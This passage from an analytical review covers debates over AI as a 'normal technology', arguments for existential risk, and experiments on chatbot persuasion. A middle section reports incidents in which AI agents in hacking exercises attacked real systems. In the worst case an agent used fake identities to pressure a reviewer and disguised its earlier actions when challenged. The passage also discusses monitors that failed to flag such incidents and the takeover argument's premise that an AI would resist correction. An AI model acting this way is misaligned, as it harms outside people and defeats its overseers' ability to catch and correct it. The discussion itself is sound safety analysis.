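The comparison with electrification works well for organisations. A law firm that bills by the hour has to change how it charges before it can profit from software that finishes the work in minutes. The comparison works less well for equipment, because factory owners had to buy motors and rebuild, while people can use AI on phones and computers they already own. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that a company can now offer a new capability to hundreds of millions of people at once, but they think this has made diffusion only slightly faster. Whether they are right depends on how much of the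 40 years factories spent replacing equipment and how much they spent reorganising work, and the history of electrification is not enough to settle the question for AI.

### Intelligence, power and control

Narayanan and Kapoor think debates about superintelligence should focus on power, the quality that matters for society, rather than intelligence. They define power as the ability to modify one's environment. People today have much the same brains as their prehistoric ancestors but far more power, because they have better tools and knowledge. On this view, a very intelligent AI has only as much power as people give it, and AI also makes the people who use it more powerful. Narayanan and Kapoor expect a growing share of human work to consist of telling AI what to do and checking the results.

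Alignment means training a model to pursue what its makers intend. Narayanan and Kapoor think it is useful for keeping control of AI but want many other controls as well. Auditors can test a system before anyone deploys it, and monitoring software can alert a person when the system behaves unexpectedly. Operators can limit the system's access to the files it needs. These controls matter because a model often lacks the context to distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones. The same persuasive email might be marketing or fraud, so spam filters and staff training protect people better than a model that refuses to write emails.

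Kulveit and colleagues fear that competition will push firms to remove human oversight. Narayanan and Kapoor expect the opposite, because poorly controlled AI would make too many mistakes to be profitable. Both predictions depend on how reliable AI becomes.

In 2025, Scott Alexander and colleagues at the AI Futures Project published *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, the most detailed reply to Narayanan and Kapoor. The project is a forecasting group best known for *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research and soon far surpasses people. Alexander and colleagues accept that audits and monitoring would help with AI of roughly human ability, but doubt that they would contain a much more capable system working against its operators. In their comparison, a good password protects a computer from ordinary thieves, but anyone targeted by a national intelligence service also has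 to worry about whether their own staff are loyal.

In their 2025 guide, Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that control without alignment "doesn't even seem particularly hard". That now looks too confident, because AI agents escaped their test environments and hacked other systems in 2026.

### Resilience instead of restricted access

Slow adoption does not protect against misuse, because a criminal can use AI to attack a hospital without making the organisational changes that a company needs. Kapoor and Narayanan accept this in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026), a reply to Derek Thompson, who agrees with them about jobs but thinks AI's dangers may justify stopping companies from releasing some models. Kapoor and Narayanan prefer resilience, the capacity of a system to withstand harm and adapt to it.

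Their main argument is that access to AI would be hard to restrict. Governments have limited the spread of nuclear weapons, at enormous cost, by controlling enriched uranium. AI has no such bottleneck. The main techniques are well known, and models that anyone can download are only months behind the best. To keep a dangerous capability from spreading, a government would have to license new models and restrict downloadable ones. If somebody then found a much cheaper way to train models, these restrictions would suddenly fail, and a society that had relied on them would be unprepared.

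"AI as Normal Technology" cites cybersecurity as a precedent for a better approach than restricting access. Fuzzers, programs that feed software unusual inputs to expose its flaws, have for years found them on a scale that people cannot match. Anyone can download fuzzers, but they have become a standard tool of defence, partly because defenders know their own systems better than attackers do. The American government tried to restrict encryption software but eventually gave up, and encryption later made online banking possible.

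Kapoor and Narayanan recommend rewarding people who report security flaws in AI systems, and using AI to test the security of schools, hospitals and power grids. To guard against biological attacks, they want companies to screen orders for synthetic biology products and governments to track dangerous materials. These measures would also help against attackers who do not use AI.

If institutions are slow to adopt AI, as Kapoor and Narayanan argue, hospitals and small government agencies will probably be slow to adopt better defences too, while attackers can use a new model on the day it appears. They partly admit this problem, saying that resilience needs many public bodies to act together, which the American government does badly. Even a few months' delay in releasing a model could therefore be valuable if defenders used the time well. Kapoor and Narayanan are open to voluntary testing before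 release for this reason, so the two approaches are less opposed than they first appear.

### The systemic harms they expect

Narayanan and Kapoor take many systemic risks seriously. Their 2025 essay names inequality, heavy job losses in particular occupations, concentration of power, mass surveillance, and the decline of the free press and democracy. They argue that if AI is a normal technology, these risks matter far more than a machine takeover. In his World Bank slides, Narayanan advises people to worry about "unchecked capitalism, not superintelligence". When the host of Capitalisn't's *What Everyone's Getting Wrong About AI with Arvind Narayanan* asked about growing ties between the American government and big technology companies, he replied that this was "absolutely something to worry about".

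Writing in Jotwell, Ohm supports much of the argument that AI is a normal technology but thinks it relies too much on resilience. Ohm would rather confront the small number of companies and investors who profit from AI, since their power makes harmful uses hard to prevent.

Narayanan and Kapoor also expect surprises. In 2021 Daniel Kokotajlo, who later co-wrote *AI 2027*, published predictions about AI up to 2026. By Narayanan and Kapoor's account, his technical predictions were remarkably accurate, but his predictions about society were mostly in the wrong direction. Few people foresaw that flattering chatbots might feed users' delusions. Many predicted that AI would soon manipulate elections, but Narayanan and Kapoor said in 2025 that this had not happened. They also warn that AI can intensify competition without benefiting anyone. For example, if both sides in a lawsuit use AI to file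 twice as many documents, each has more to read and neither gains an advantage.

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan announced a research organisation to study the limits on AI's impact. They call institutions "an important source of stability" but say that they need serious reform. Hartzog and Silbey's argument threatens this part of the theory, because courts, regulators and professional codes impose many of the limits that Narayanan and Kapoor expect to slow AI. A doctor's fear of being sued, for example, discourages reckless use of AI only as long as the courts work. If AI damages institutions faster than they can adapt, it also weakens these limits.

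### How fast people are taking it up

The number of people who use AI has grown very quickly. ChatGPT went from 100 million weekly users in 2023 to more than 800 million by October 2025, according to Tech.eu's *ChatGPT has more than 800 million weekly active users, says Altman*. In September 2026, OpenAI had 1.2 billion weekly users, roughly one in seven people in the world. Alphabet said the following month that Google's Gemini app had passed 1 billion monthly users, up from 650 million a year earlier, according to PPC Land's *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn, Alphabet says*.

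Narayanan and Kapoor reply that such figures measure how many people have tried AI, not how much it has changed what they do. In August 2024, 40% of American adults were using generative AI, but workers used it for only 0.5 to 3.5% of their working hours. If AI made those hours 25% more productive, national productivity would rise by only 0.125 to 0.875%.

The distinction is sound, but later events have weakened some of the evidence Narayanan and Kapoor gave for it in 2025. They noted that ChatGPT took about two months to reach 100 million users and then apparently another year to reach 200 million, which suggested that growth slowed once curious early users had joined. Growth later sped up again. They also reported that fewer than 1% of ChatGPT's users chose its "thinking" models, which reason at length before answering, on any given day. When OpenAI introduced GPT-5, ChatGPT began to choose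 the model automatically, and use of the thinking models rose dramatically, which showed that the earlier low use was largely due to a problem with the product rather than to people being slow to change their habits.

Alexander and colleagues argue that the boldest users set the pace of AI adoption, whatever cautious hospitals and courts decide. They cite a study in which 76% of doctors had used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, and another in which AI use among legal professionals rose from 19% to 79% in a year. In their view, AI spreads easily because people can consult it as they would a colleague, often without asking their employer.

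Narayanan and Kapoor respond with an American Medical Association survey in which most doctors used AI, but often for routine tasks such as transcribing dictated notes. About 12% asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, compared with 11% the year before. The gap between this 12% and the other survey's 76% is probably due in large part to differences in what the surveys asked and whom they asked. Neither figure measures how often a chatbot changed a patient's treatment, which matters most for this dispute.

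Alexander and colleagues also doubt that hours of use are a good measure of importance, since an official could get a national tariff policy from a chatbot in one sitting. They are right that a few minutes can matter a great deal when the user is powerful, and a survey of working hours would miss this. But while such cases show that AI can influence a decision, they are weak evidence of whether whole organisations are changing.

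Lee Vinsel, who studies how people adopt and use technologies, thinks AI adoption so far has been ordinary, "boring even". *GenAI as Normal Technology Adoption* (2026), Vinsel's remarks to a conference of historians in November, draws on decades of sociological research. Publicity leads people to experiment, early adopters show others what is possible, and most people wait until a tool is clearly useful and easy to learn. People stop using tools that disappoint them. Vinsel adds that AI tools are now plainly useful for historical research. But the talk describes how people adopt technologies and does not measure how fast they are adopting AI. AI could also have extraordinary effects even if people adopt it in the usual way.

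### Eleven days to rewrite a program

Software engineering is a harder case for Narayanan and Kapoor's argument. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (July 2026), Jarred Sumner described rewriting Bun, a tool for running JavaScript programs, in a different programming language. Bun had about 535,000 lines of code, and the work took 11 days with one engineer supervising Anthropic's model Claude.

The conditions were unusually favourable. The old program defined what the new one had to do, so the engineer could check the result by comparing the two. One team also controlled the whole project and needed no regulator's permission. Few hospitals or courts work under such conditions. Still, the port shows that a large engineering job can shrink to days when results are easy to check and few people have to agree. That is compatible with a thesis about AI's effects on society, but the "timescale of decades"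 clearly does not apply to every kind of work.

It also supports a more specific claim by Alexander and colleagues, that the adopters who matter most are AI laboratories, governments and armed forces. Laboratories are skilled with AI and face little regulation, so they can use a new model as soon as they build it. AI already writes most of the leading laboratories' code. If the dangerous changes happen inside laboratories, slow adoption elsewhere gives much less protection.

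### Recursive self-improvement

The deepest disagreement is about recursive self-improvement, in which AI improves AI and each improvement speeds up the next. *Lab vs. Life* contrasts *AI 2027*, where superintelligence emerges in relative isolation inside a laboratory, with the view of Narayanan and Kapoor, who expect progress to depend on repeated exchanges between research and practical use.

In 2025 Alexander and colleagues expected AI to begin improving itself within 2 to 10 years, and expected this eventually to make current estimates of AI's limits irrelevant. They do not predict a sudden jump, but argue that even smooth growth could be too fast for anyone to adapt to.

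Alexander and colleagues also dispute that self-driving cars show learning must be slow. Teenagers learn to drive in a few months, so the two decades that cars needed may show only that AI learned inefficiently from experience. If AI learned as efficiently as people do, it would need far fewer experiments. This is a good argument about learning speed, but the legal and organisational limits would remain. A car that learned to drive in a day would still need permission to use the road. Alexander and colleagues suggest that superintelligent AI could influence bureaucracies to cut red tape, but this assumes abilities that Narayanan and Kapoor doubt.

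The two sides also differ over how to treat an uncertain danger. Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment a speculative risk, meaning that further research might show the true risk to be zero. Alexander and colleagues reply that people who dismissed a COVID-19 pandemic as too speculative in early 2020 lost valuable time. The COVID-19 example is a fair reason to prepare for speculative risks, but it does not help in choosing among them, since many speculative fears have come to nothing.

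Narayanan returned to self-improvement in *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), a July keynote to the International Conference on Machine Learning in Seoul. Narayanan holds that the framework is correct "unless and until there is some future discontinuity", such as one caused by recursive self-improvement. The talk argues that people should take this possibility seriously, but that nothing companies achieve in a laboratory will suddenly put everyone out of work. Narayanan expects jobs to change radically and hopes for a "co-superintelligence" of people and AI working together. In *Intelligence Isn't Power* (2026), an October episode of The Ezra Klein Show, Narayanan defended the comparison with earlier technologies.

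In their 2025 guide, Narayanan and Kapoor said their argument would hold even if AI began to improve itself, because many of the limits on its power lie outside the technology. They conceded in a footnote that they were more likely to be wrong in that case. The keynote includes this concession in its opening argument. This is more candid, but it means the framework offers the least guidance on self-improving AI, its critics' main worry.

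### Could the thesis be false?

Some critics think "normal" is now used so broadly that it could describe almost anything. *Is "AI as Normal Technology" a misnomer?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, discusses an interview in which Narayanan seemed to foresee company heads handing most of their big decisions to AI, and questions how such a technology could be called normal. Ohm regards the phrase's breadth as a strength because it unites people who disagree about much else and leaves the burden of proof with those who predict something unprecedented. Watters, who wants people to refuse AI, remains outside that group.

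Narayanan and Kapoor call their thesis "almost tautological". They say they are making the weak claim that a long chain of causes separates a new capability from its effects on society, and that people can intervene at many points along it. They also say that neither a disappointing model nor a breakthrough should change anyone's mind, because their argument never depended on AI's abilities levelling off. This position is consistent, and it explains why the mathematical discoveries of 2026 do not refute them. But the weak claim is compatible with change over five years or fifty. To judge how long it has, a government needs the stronger claim that the transformation will take decades.

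That stronger claim could prove wrong. Narayanan and Kapoor predict that adoption will stay slow where mistakes have serious consequences. It would be strong evidence against their view if, within a few years, hospitals and courts in many countries let general-purpose models make final decisions without human review, or if most large industries reorganised rapidly and the change showed in national productivity and employment figures. Record numbers of users would not be enough to refute their view.

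"AI as Normal Technology" also predicts that AI will not do meaningfully better than trained people at forecasting events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. The forecasting claim is easier to test. A common measure, the Brier score, squares the gap between the forecast and the outcome, so lower scores are better. A forecaster who gives 80% to something that happens scores 0.04, and one who gives 60% scores 0.16. The claim would be refuted if AI outscored expert teams by a large margin over a long period.

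Such a test needs a rule about which tools the human team may use. Narayanan and Kapoor count AI use as part of human ability, and expect better AI to improve human results too. A team that could copy the AI's forecasts would never fall far behind it, however little its members contributed. In their original prediction, Narayanan and Kapoor allowed the team only "simple automated tools", and a fair test would have to keep that limit.

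Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction for 2027 is the first of their predictions that can be checked. When the *AI 2027* team asked them what the world would look like that year, they replied that it would look "pretty much like the world in 2025".

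## Objections to the case for existential catastrophe

*AI 2027* draws on an idea that the mathematician I. J. Good suggested in 1965, that a machine cleverer than its engineers could design a better machine, which could then design an even better one. Bostrom developed the idea in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, and it is now the standard argument for a decisive catastrophe.

### The standard argument

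The philosophers Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, describe reasoning that comes down to five premises:

1. AI becomes able to improve AI, and each improvement speeds up the next.
2. This leads to a superintelligence, an AI that far surpasses people in almost every kind of thinking.
3. Its goals differ from what people want, because nobody can specify exactly what they want.
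4. Almost any goal is easier to reach for a machine that stays switched on, keeps its goals and gathers resources, so it resists correction.
5. It plans and persuades so much better than people do that they cannot stop it.

If all five premises hold, humanity permanently loses control and may die out. The usual illustration of the third is King Midas, who wished that everything he touched would turn to gold and then could not eat.

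The first premise matters mainly because rapid self-improvement would leave little time to correct mistakes. The last three premises could still hold if superintelligence developed over thirty years, so refuting the first shows only that people would have more time. Swoboda and colleagues also describe a separate route to extinction, in which people use AI to make biological or chemical weapons. This route requires neither superintelligence nor a machine with goals, so most objections to the standard argument do not apply to it.

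### Defining superintelligence

In *Artificial General Intelligence* (2025), Milton Mueller of Georgia Tech calls artificial general intelligence (AGI) an illusion that distorts the governance of digital technology. AGI usually means AI that performs a wide range of tasks about as well as people, and superintelligence is the supposed next stage. Mueller objects that nobody has defined either term well enough to base policy on it.

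A review of 81 peer-reviewed papers on existential risk from AI supports the complaint. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026), who searched two journal databases in September 2024, found AGI "notoriously ill-defined". Some papers linked it to consciousness and assumed that machines would become conscious as they improved, without explaining how. People also disagree about whether AGI already exists. Salvaggio (2026), in *The Illusion of AGI, or What Language Models Can Do Without Thought*, disputes a commentary in Nature that said it does.

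Proponents can reply that a machine need not be conscious, or good at everything, to be dangerous. The philosopher Leonard Dung, in one of the papers under review, requires only that it surpass people in some strategically important areas, such as planning, persuasion, hacking and science. Researchers can test for these abilities separately. But this reply makes the fifth premise harder to defend, because superintelligence no longer includes superhuman persuasion by definition. A machine that solves famous problems in mathematics may still be no more persuasive than a skilled human.

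Mueller also thinks computer scientists are poorly placed to predict how AI will affect society. Bareis and colleagues found that almost none of the 81 papers considered the conditions that AI development depends on, such as investment, politics and access to chips. The objection is fair against the fifth premise, which is partly about how governments, companies and the public would respond, but much weaker against the first and third, which are mostly about how AI systems work. The review also left out books and blogs, where much of the debate takes place. Much of *AI 2027*, for example, is about rivalry between the United States and China.

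### Sixty years without an explosion

El Louadi (2025), in *Humanity in the Age of AI*, objects that nobody has observed what the argument for existential catastrophe requires. By November 2025, attempts at AI self-improvement had levelled off after a cycle or two, and people had devised every major new design of the previous three years. Models often flattered their users, which looked more like excessive deference than the pursuit of their own goals. El Louadi also says that ordinary techniques were making dangerous failures much rarer.

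Some of this evidence is weaker than it looks. El Louadi reports that annual gains on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell from 16.1 points in 2021 to 3.6 in 2025, while research spending rose steeply. But scores can't exceed 100%, so gains have to shrink as scores approach that limit. Improving from 80% to 90% halves a model's errors, and so does improving from 90% to 95%, although the second gain is half as large.

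El Louadi also presents a graph of smooth progress with no sudden acceleration. El Louadi calculated the curve from growth in computing power instead of measuring models. In the formula, more computing power steadily improves performance, so the graph could not have revealed AI speeding up its own development. Epoch AI, a research group that does measure capabilities, found that the best score on its index of many tests began to rise about 90% faster in April 2024. That roughly coincided with the rise of reasoning models and heavier use of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and reward, so the faster rise need not be a sign of self-improvement.

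How much the lack of observations matters depends on when we should have expected to see self-improvement. Suppose someone in 2025 thought the first premise as likely as not. If the premise being true would have made visible self-improvement 80% likely by then, seeing none should reduce their confidence to about 17%. If it would have made it only 10% likely, because AI was not yet good enough at research, their confidence should fall only to about 47%. Machines could hardly redesign themselves before they could write useful programs, so the lack of self-improvement during most of the sixty years since Good is very weak evidence against the premise.

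### Thorstad on the limits to growth

The philosopher David Thorstad doubts that AI will improve itself at an exponential or faster rate until it surpasses people by as much as people surpass mice. As Bareis and colleagues report, he argues that research is becoming less productive, that hardware is improving more slowly, and that any method eventually runs into physical limits. He calls predictions of such growth "extraordinary claims" that need equally extraordinary evidence.

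Physical limits must exist, but they may lie far above human ability. Slower hardware improvement is also less of an obstacle if AI progress comes mostly from better methods. Kaplan (2026), the chief science officer of Anthropic, says in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that it has in recent years. Thorstad's point about research productivity is harder to answer, because AI would have to add research effort faster than the remaining problems became harder.

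A temporary or one-off gain in speed would not make AI progress explosive. Suppose each new generation of AI takes twelve months to develop. If help from AI cuts this to six months and it stays there, progress is twice as fast but does not keep accelerating. If each generation instead halves the time needed for the next, they take 12, 6, 3, 1.5 months and so on, and any number of them would fit into two years.

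### What the loss data show

In 2026 progress did speed up by at least one measure, pretraining loss. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. The loss measures how badly the model predicts text it has not seen, so lower is better. In November OpenAI published the loss for 13 models going back to GPT-3.5, using its own code as the test text. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) analysed these figures for the evaluation group METR in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. They calculated that loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast.

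El Louadi had emphasised that there was no such break. But AI improving AI is only one possible cause of the break. The pseudonymous commenter gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, argues that OpenAI had failed for two years to scale up pretraining, then solved the problem and applied the human research accumulated in that time all at once. If that is right, the rapid fall should slow when the backlog runs out. Broader measures of capability also show no matching break, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), an article about a later METR note.

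Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, takes METR's findings on Anthropic as strong evidence that AI will soon automate AI research, but only moderate evidence of an intelligence explosion. He thinks AI has already roughly doubled the speed of research, and that a shortage of computing power has not limited this speedup so far but still could. The blogger nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, suggests a less dramatic explanation for Anthropic's faster progress. OpenAI's rate of progress doubled in 2024 with the arrival of reasoning models, and Anthropic's doubled in late 2025, perhaps because Anthropic got the same benefit from reinforcement learning a year later.

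El Louadi's statement that people devise all the important advances is out of date, since AI now does a growing share of the research. But the first premise also requires each gain to make the next one come faster, and a few months of data from two companies cannot establish that.

### Agents that attacked real systems

Events in 2026 are also relevant to the third and fourth premises. OpenAI disclosed that its models had attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models (Constellation Research, *UK's AISI finds 19 instances*). Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which its models broke into outside systems during cybersecurity tests. It had told the models they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had left them connected.

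The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, found a similar problem in July. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of a hacking exercise with seven models. In ten runs, an agent took unauthorised action against real people or organisations. Nine of these were among the 43 runs of Anthropic's Mythos 5, and one was among the 35 runs of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The other five models took no such action in their 44 runs. In the worst case, the agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and used fake identities to pressure the reviewer, who refused. AISI found no evidence of resulting harm.

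The conditions were unusual. AISI had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the safeguards against hacking, and in some runs a faulty instruction made the exercise look impossible to solve legitimately. Mythos 5 also often stated in its written reasoning that its targets were simulated. But AISI's follow-up study, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly et al., 2026), found that the model's stated reasons for this were invalid. In replications, Mythos 5 often attacked even in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. The study found similar results with other companies' models.

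Security expert Schneier (2026), in *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges*, calls this "genie behavior". As with Midas, the trouble came from pursuing a request without the limits the requester took for granted. The incidents are therefore good evidence for part of the third premise, namely that a capable model can do serious things its makers did not want. They also illustrate part of the fourth, because deception was useful for a task that did not mention it.

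These cases are not evidence that models have lasting goals of their own. Anthropic found no sign in its four cases that the models had goals beyond the task or tried to evade oversight, and some of them tried to stop the exercise. The worst of AISI's cases is more troubling in this respect, because the agent altered its earlier activity to look harmless when somebody challenged it, but it was still trying to complete the exercise.

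None of these models was a superintelligence, so their behavior does not affect the second premise. If anything, the fifth premise looks weaker, because AISI ended all the runs within an hour of the alert and an ordinary code review blocked the most serious attack. But AISI says the margin was narrow in several cases. Anthropic also found that one kind of monitor would have missed its worst incident, because the model's written reasoning led the monitor to conclude that the targets were not real.

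Some evidence supports El Louadi's claim that alignment is improving. In a simulated version of one exercise, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for two newer models. However, Anthropic's pre-release tests had not revealed misalignment this severe, so good test results provide limited reassurance about the next model.

### Chances to intervene

The psychologist Steven Pinker responds to the idea of an all-powerful, malevolent computer with "don't build one." Swoboda and colleagues expand this into an argument that people would have several chances to prevent catastrophe. People could decline to build a superintelligence, keep control of the energy and chips it needs, avoid automating the whole economy, keep it away from weapons of mass destruction, or switch it off. The researcher Blake Richards and his co-authors add that a superintelligence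 would depend on people to keep it running, much as people depend on plants for oxygen, so it would have reason to preserve people.

Swoboda and colleagues doubt that the later checkpoints would help, because a superintelligence could make money on financial markets, impersonate people and persuade others to work for it. That may be so, but the argument assumes the abilities that critics question. Skill also cannot overcome every disadvantage. A perfect chess player who started without a queen would probably lose to a grandmaster. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that much would depend on how much power people had already given the superintelligence.

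The decision to build is a better checkpoint, provided that people can tell when they have reached it. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the company's loss data partly to help with this. He proposed that laboratories set common limits based on loss and other measurements, and cross each limit only when they could understand and monitor their models well enough. Kaplan welcomed the effort but pointed out that loss does not capture reinforcement learning. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, gives the example of OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3, which had about the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. A limit on loss alone would have treated the two models the same and given laboratories a reason to rely more on reinforcement learning.

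### Human failings

Other critics think the real danger comes from people, including companies that release AI products carelessly, users who trust them too much, regulators who fail to look ahead, and criminals who misuse them. As Swoboda and colleagues reconstruct the argument, AI could not threaten humanity's existence without some human failing, so reducing such failings would reduce the risk. On this view, there are already good reasons to reduce them, so there is little need to spend much on studying a takeover by superintelligent AI.

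The last step does not follow, because people may need to study takeover scenarios to find out which failings matter most. The first step also risks becoming trivially true, because almost any disaster can be traced back to somebody's mistake. Swoboda and colleagues add that people may be unable to overcome their failings in time, and might get only one chance to deal with a superintelligence.

The AISI incident shows why it is hard to separate human failures from machine failures. It would not have happened if staff had restricted internet access. But five of the seven models took no unauthorised action, so the outcome also seems to have depended on the model. Better precautions and better alignment would each have helped, so work on one does not remove the need for the other.

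### Probabilities without data

Bareis and colleagues argue that nobody can prove or disprove claims about existential risk from AI, and that exact figures make speculation look like science. One paper they reviewed estimated that using language models as agents could cut the risk of catastrophe to about 0.05%. Another concluded that AI would permanently disempower humanity by 2100.

The standard argument makes such disagreement easy because it multiplies the probabilities of five premises. Someone who gives each premise a 90% chance, assuming the earlier ones are true, gets a 59% chance that all five hold, while someone who gives each 10% gets 0.001%. There is no record of past superintelligences to show which estimate is closer.

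A government that declines to estimate the risk and spends nothing on prevention is still acting as if the risk were very small or impossible to reduce, and it has no better data for that belief. Engineers estimate the risk of accidents that have never happened by studying the parts that could fail, which works well for a power station because pumps and valves have failure records. For AI, researchers can at least test some steps of the argument. If AI did nearly all AI research for several years and progress did not accelerate, the first premise would look much less plausible. The objection is therefore strong against precise estimates of extinction risk, but parts of the argument can still be tested.

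### Which objections reach the gradual scenarios

The objections to superintelligence and explosive growth mostly do not apply to gradual disempowerment, which requires AI that can replace most workers but does not require it to arrive quickly. Thorstad's limits would matter here only if they kept AI from reaching that level.

El Louadi accepts job losses and concentrated economic power as observable dangers, but the evidence for them is uneven. El Louadi counts more than 300 million jobs "at risk" as a current impact, although these are jobs that people might lose in the future. Nobody has observed a society permanently losing its influence to AI either, so the "not observed" objection applies to that outcome of gradual change as much as to a takeover.

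Mueller's doubt about computer scientists applies more strongly to the gradual theories, because those theories are mainly predictions about markets, states and culture. Jedlička makes a similar criticism of these theories. The lack of data is just as serious, since nobody has measured the links between institutions or located Kasirzadeh's thresholds.

A gradual decline would offer many more chances to intervene than a sudden takeover, and no superintelligence would be trying to prevent intervention. But each chance would be easier to miss. Switching off one dangerous machine might be very expensive for its owner, but removing AI from hospitals, banks and tax offices that had come to depend on it would hurt almost everyone. The argument from human failings strengthens the case for gradual catastrophe, since careless adoption and weak regulation could lead a society to depend on AI that it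 no longer controls.

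## What controlled experiments show about persuasion, learning and skill

Researchers have run randomised experiments on whether AI changes what individuals believe or can do. The experiments on political persuasion have been very large, while those on learning have been much smaller. Researchers have also begun to study what happens when many people, or many AI agents, rely on the same model.

### How far a chatbot can move opinions

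*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, December 2025) describes the largest experiment, in which nearly 77,000 British adults discussed a political issue with a language model. The researchers tested 19 models on 707 issues and instructed each model to persuade people of a particular position. Participants rated their agreement from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation, which lasted nine minutes on average. In the average condition, they ended up 9.4 points closer to the model's position than people who had no persuasive conversation. The best combination of model, training and instructions would have moved participants by an estimated 15.9 points, or 26.5 if they initially disagreed. A month later, between 36 and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained.

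Opinions of presidential candidates moved less. In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) had more than 2,300 Americans talk to a chatbot that supported either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump in the 2024 election. Harris voters moved almost four points out of 100 towards Trump, and Trump voters moved about 2.3 points towards Harris, according to Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*. The effects were larger before the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland, where participants were 6 to 10 percentage points more likely to say they would vote for a candidate if the chatbot had argued for that candidate instead of the opponent. But the Canadian chatbots did not make their candidates' existing supporters significantly more likely to vote.

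These effects are large by the standards of politics. Vargiu and Nai (2025), in their commentary on both studies, *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, put the effect of political advertising on vote choice at less than one percentage point. But this comparison favors the chatbots, because people in an experiment pay attention and voters often ignore advertisements. Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, ran a fairer test by comparing chatbots with campaign videos among the same kind of participant. They tested 10,417 people and found the two about equally persuasive.

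Newer models did better. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, found that a conversation with a chatbot raised support for letting illegal immigrants pay the lower college fees of state residents by 20.3 percentage points, compared with 13.5 for a video. Some of the difference may come from the extra time people spent on the subject, since the video lasted a minute at most and the chatbots typically wrote more than 600 words.

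AI now also persuades people in writing better than skilled humans do. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) recruited 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, for their study *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, and paid them to prepare. The AI models still moved opinions 4.6 points more than the debaters did. The models wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers held a model to human length and speed, it only tied with debaters who had received extra coaching. Five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable.

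*Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments with 14,779 British adults, in which a short conversation with a chatbot raised the share of people who signed a real petition by 12.8 and 19.7 percentage points. The approaches that changed opinions most were not the ones that produced the most signatures. Opinions changed mainly among people who had not supported the cause, while the extra signatures came mainly from people who already did. So a chatbot could affect politics by getting supporters to act, without changing anyone's mind. However, signing a petition takes little effort, and the experiments did not test more demanding actions.

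### Facts, falsehoods and false beliefs

In the Science experiment, models persuaded people mostly by making many factual claims. Models told to use facts and evidence were 27% more persuasive than models simply told to persuade. Additional training for persuasion made models up to 51% more persuasive. Tailoring arguments to the individual added less than one point, which weakens the case for the common fear that AI will manipulate people by exploiting their personal data.

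The most persuasive models also made more mistakes. Hackenburg and colleagues rated 81% of all claims as accurate, but for one version of GPT-4o they rated only 62% as accurate when they told it to use facts, compared with 78% when they did not. Telling a model to invent information did not make it more persuasive, so the errors look like a by-product of making so many claims. Participants were bad at noticing these errors. In the experiment with debaters, people whose partner made more inaccurate claims were hardly any more likely to think the partner had lied. Lin and colleagues found that chatbots arguing for right-leaning candidates made more inaccurate claims in all three countries, although the researchers had told them to stick to the facts.

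Instructing a model to use information can make it less persuasive. In the experiments by Chen and colleagues, this instruction reduced GPT-4.1's effect from 17.1 percentage points to 12.7. Findings also differ on whether conversation increases persuasion. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) found that neither tailored nor interactive messages were clearly more persuasive than a generic one. The Science experiment found conversations 41 to 52% more persuasive than a written message, and this result carries more weight because of the experiment's size.

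The same ability can correct false beliefs. In *Just the Facts* (2026), conversations with AI reduced belief in conspiracy theories by 11.6 points when the model gave relevant facts and counterarguments without being told to persuade. When the researchers warned participants that the AI would try to change their minds, belief still fell by 9.1 points. The effect was much weaker when the model had to argue without evidence. But *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation but Build No Lasting Discernment* (2025) found that participants did not become lastingly better at spotting falsehoods themselves.

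AI can also improve conversations between people. In *Leveraging AI for democratic discourse* (2023), Argyle, Bail and colleagues gave one person in a heated political discussion an assistant that suggested how to word messages. The other person rated the conversation more highly, and both became more willing to let their opponents express their views, though neither changed position on the policy.

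Distrust makes chatbots less persuasive, whether their influence is helpful or harmful. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* tested this with conversations in which ChatGPT tried to correct misconceptions about economics. ChatGPT was less likely to persuade people who thought it was politically biased.

### Eight weeks of hidden persuasion

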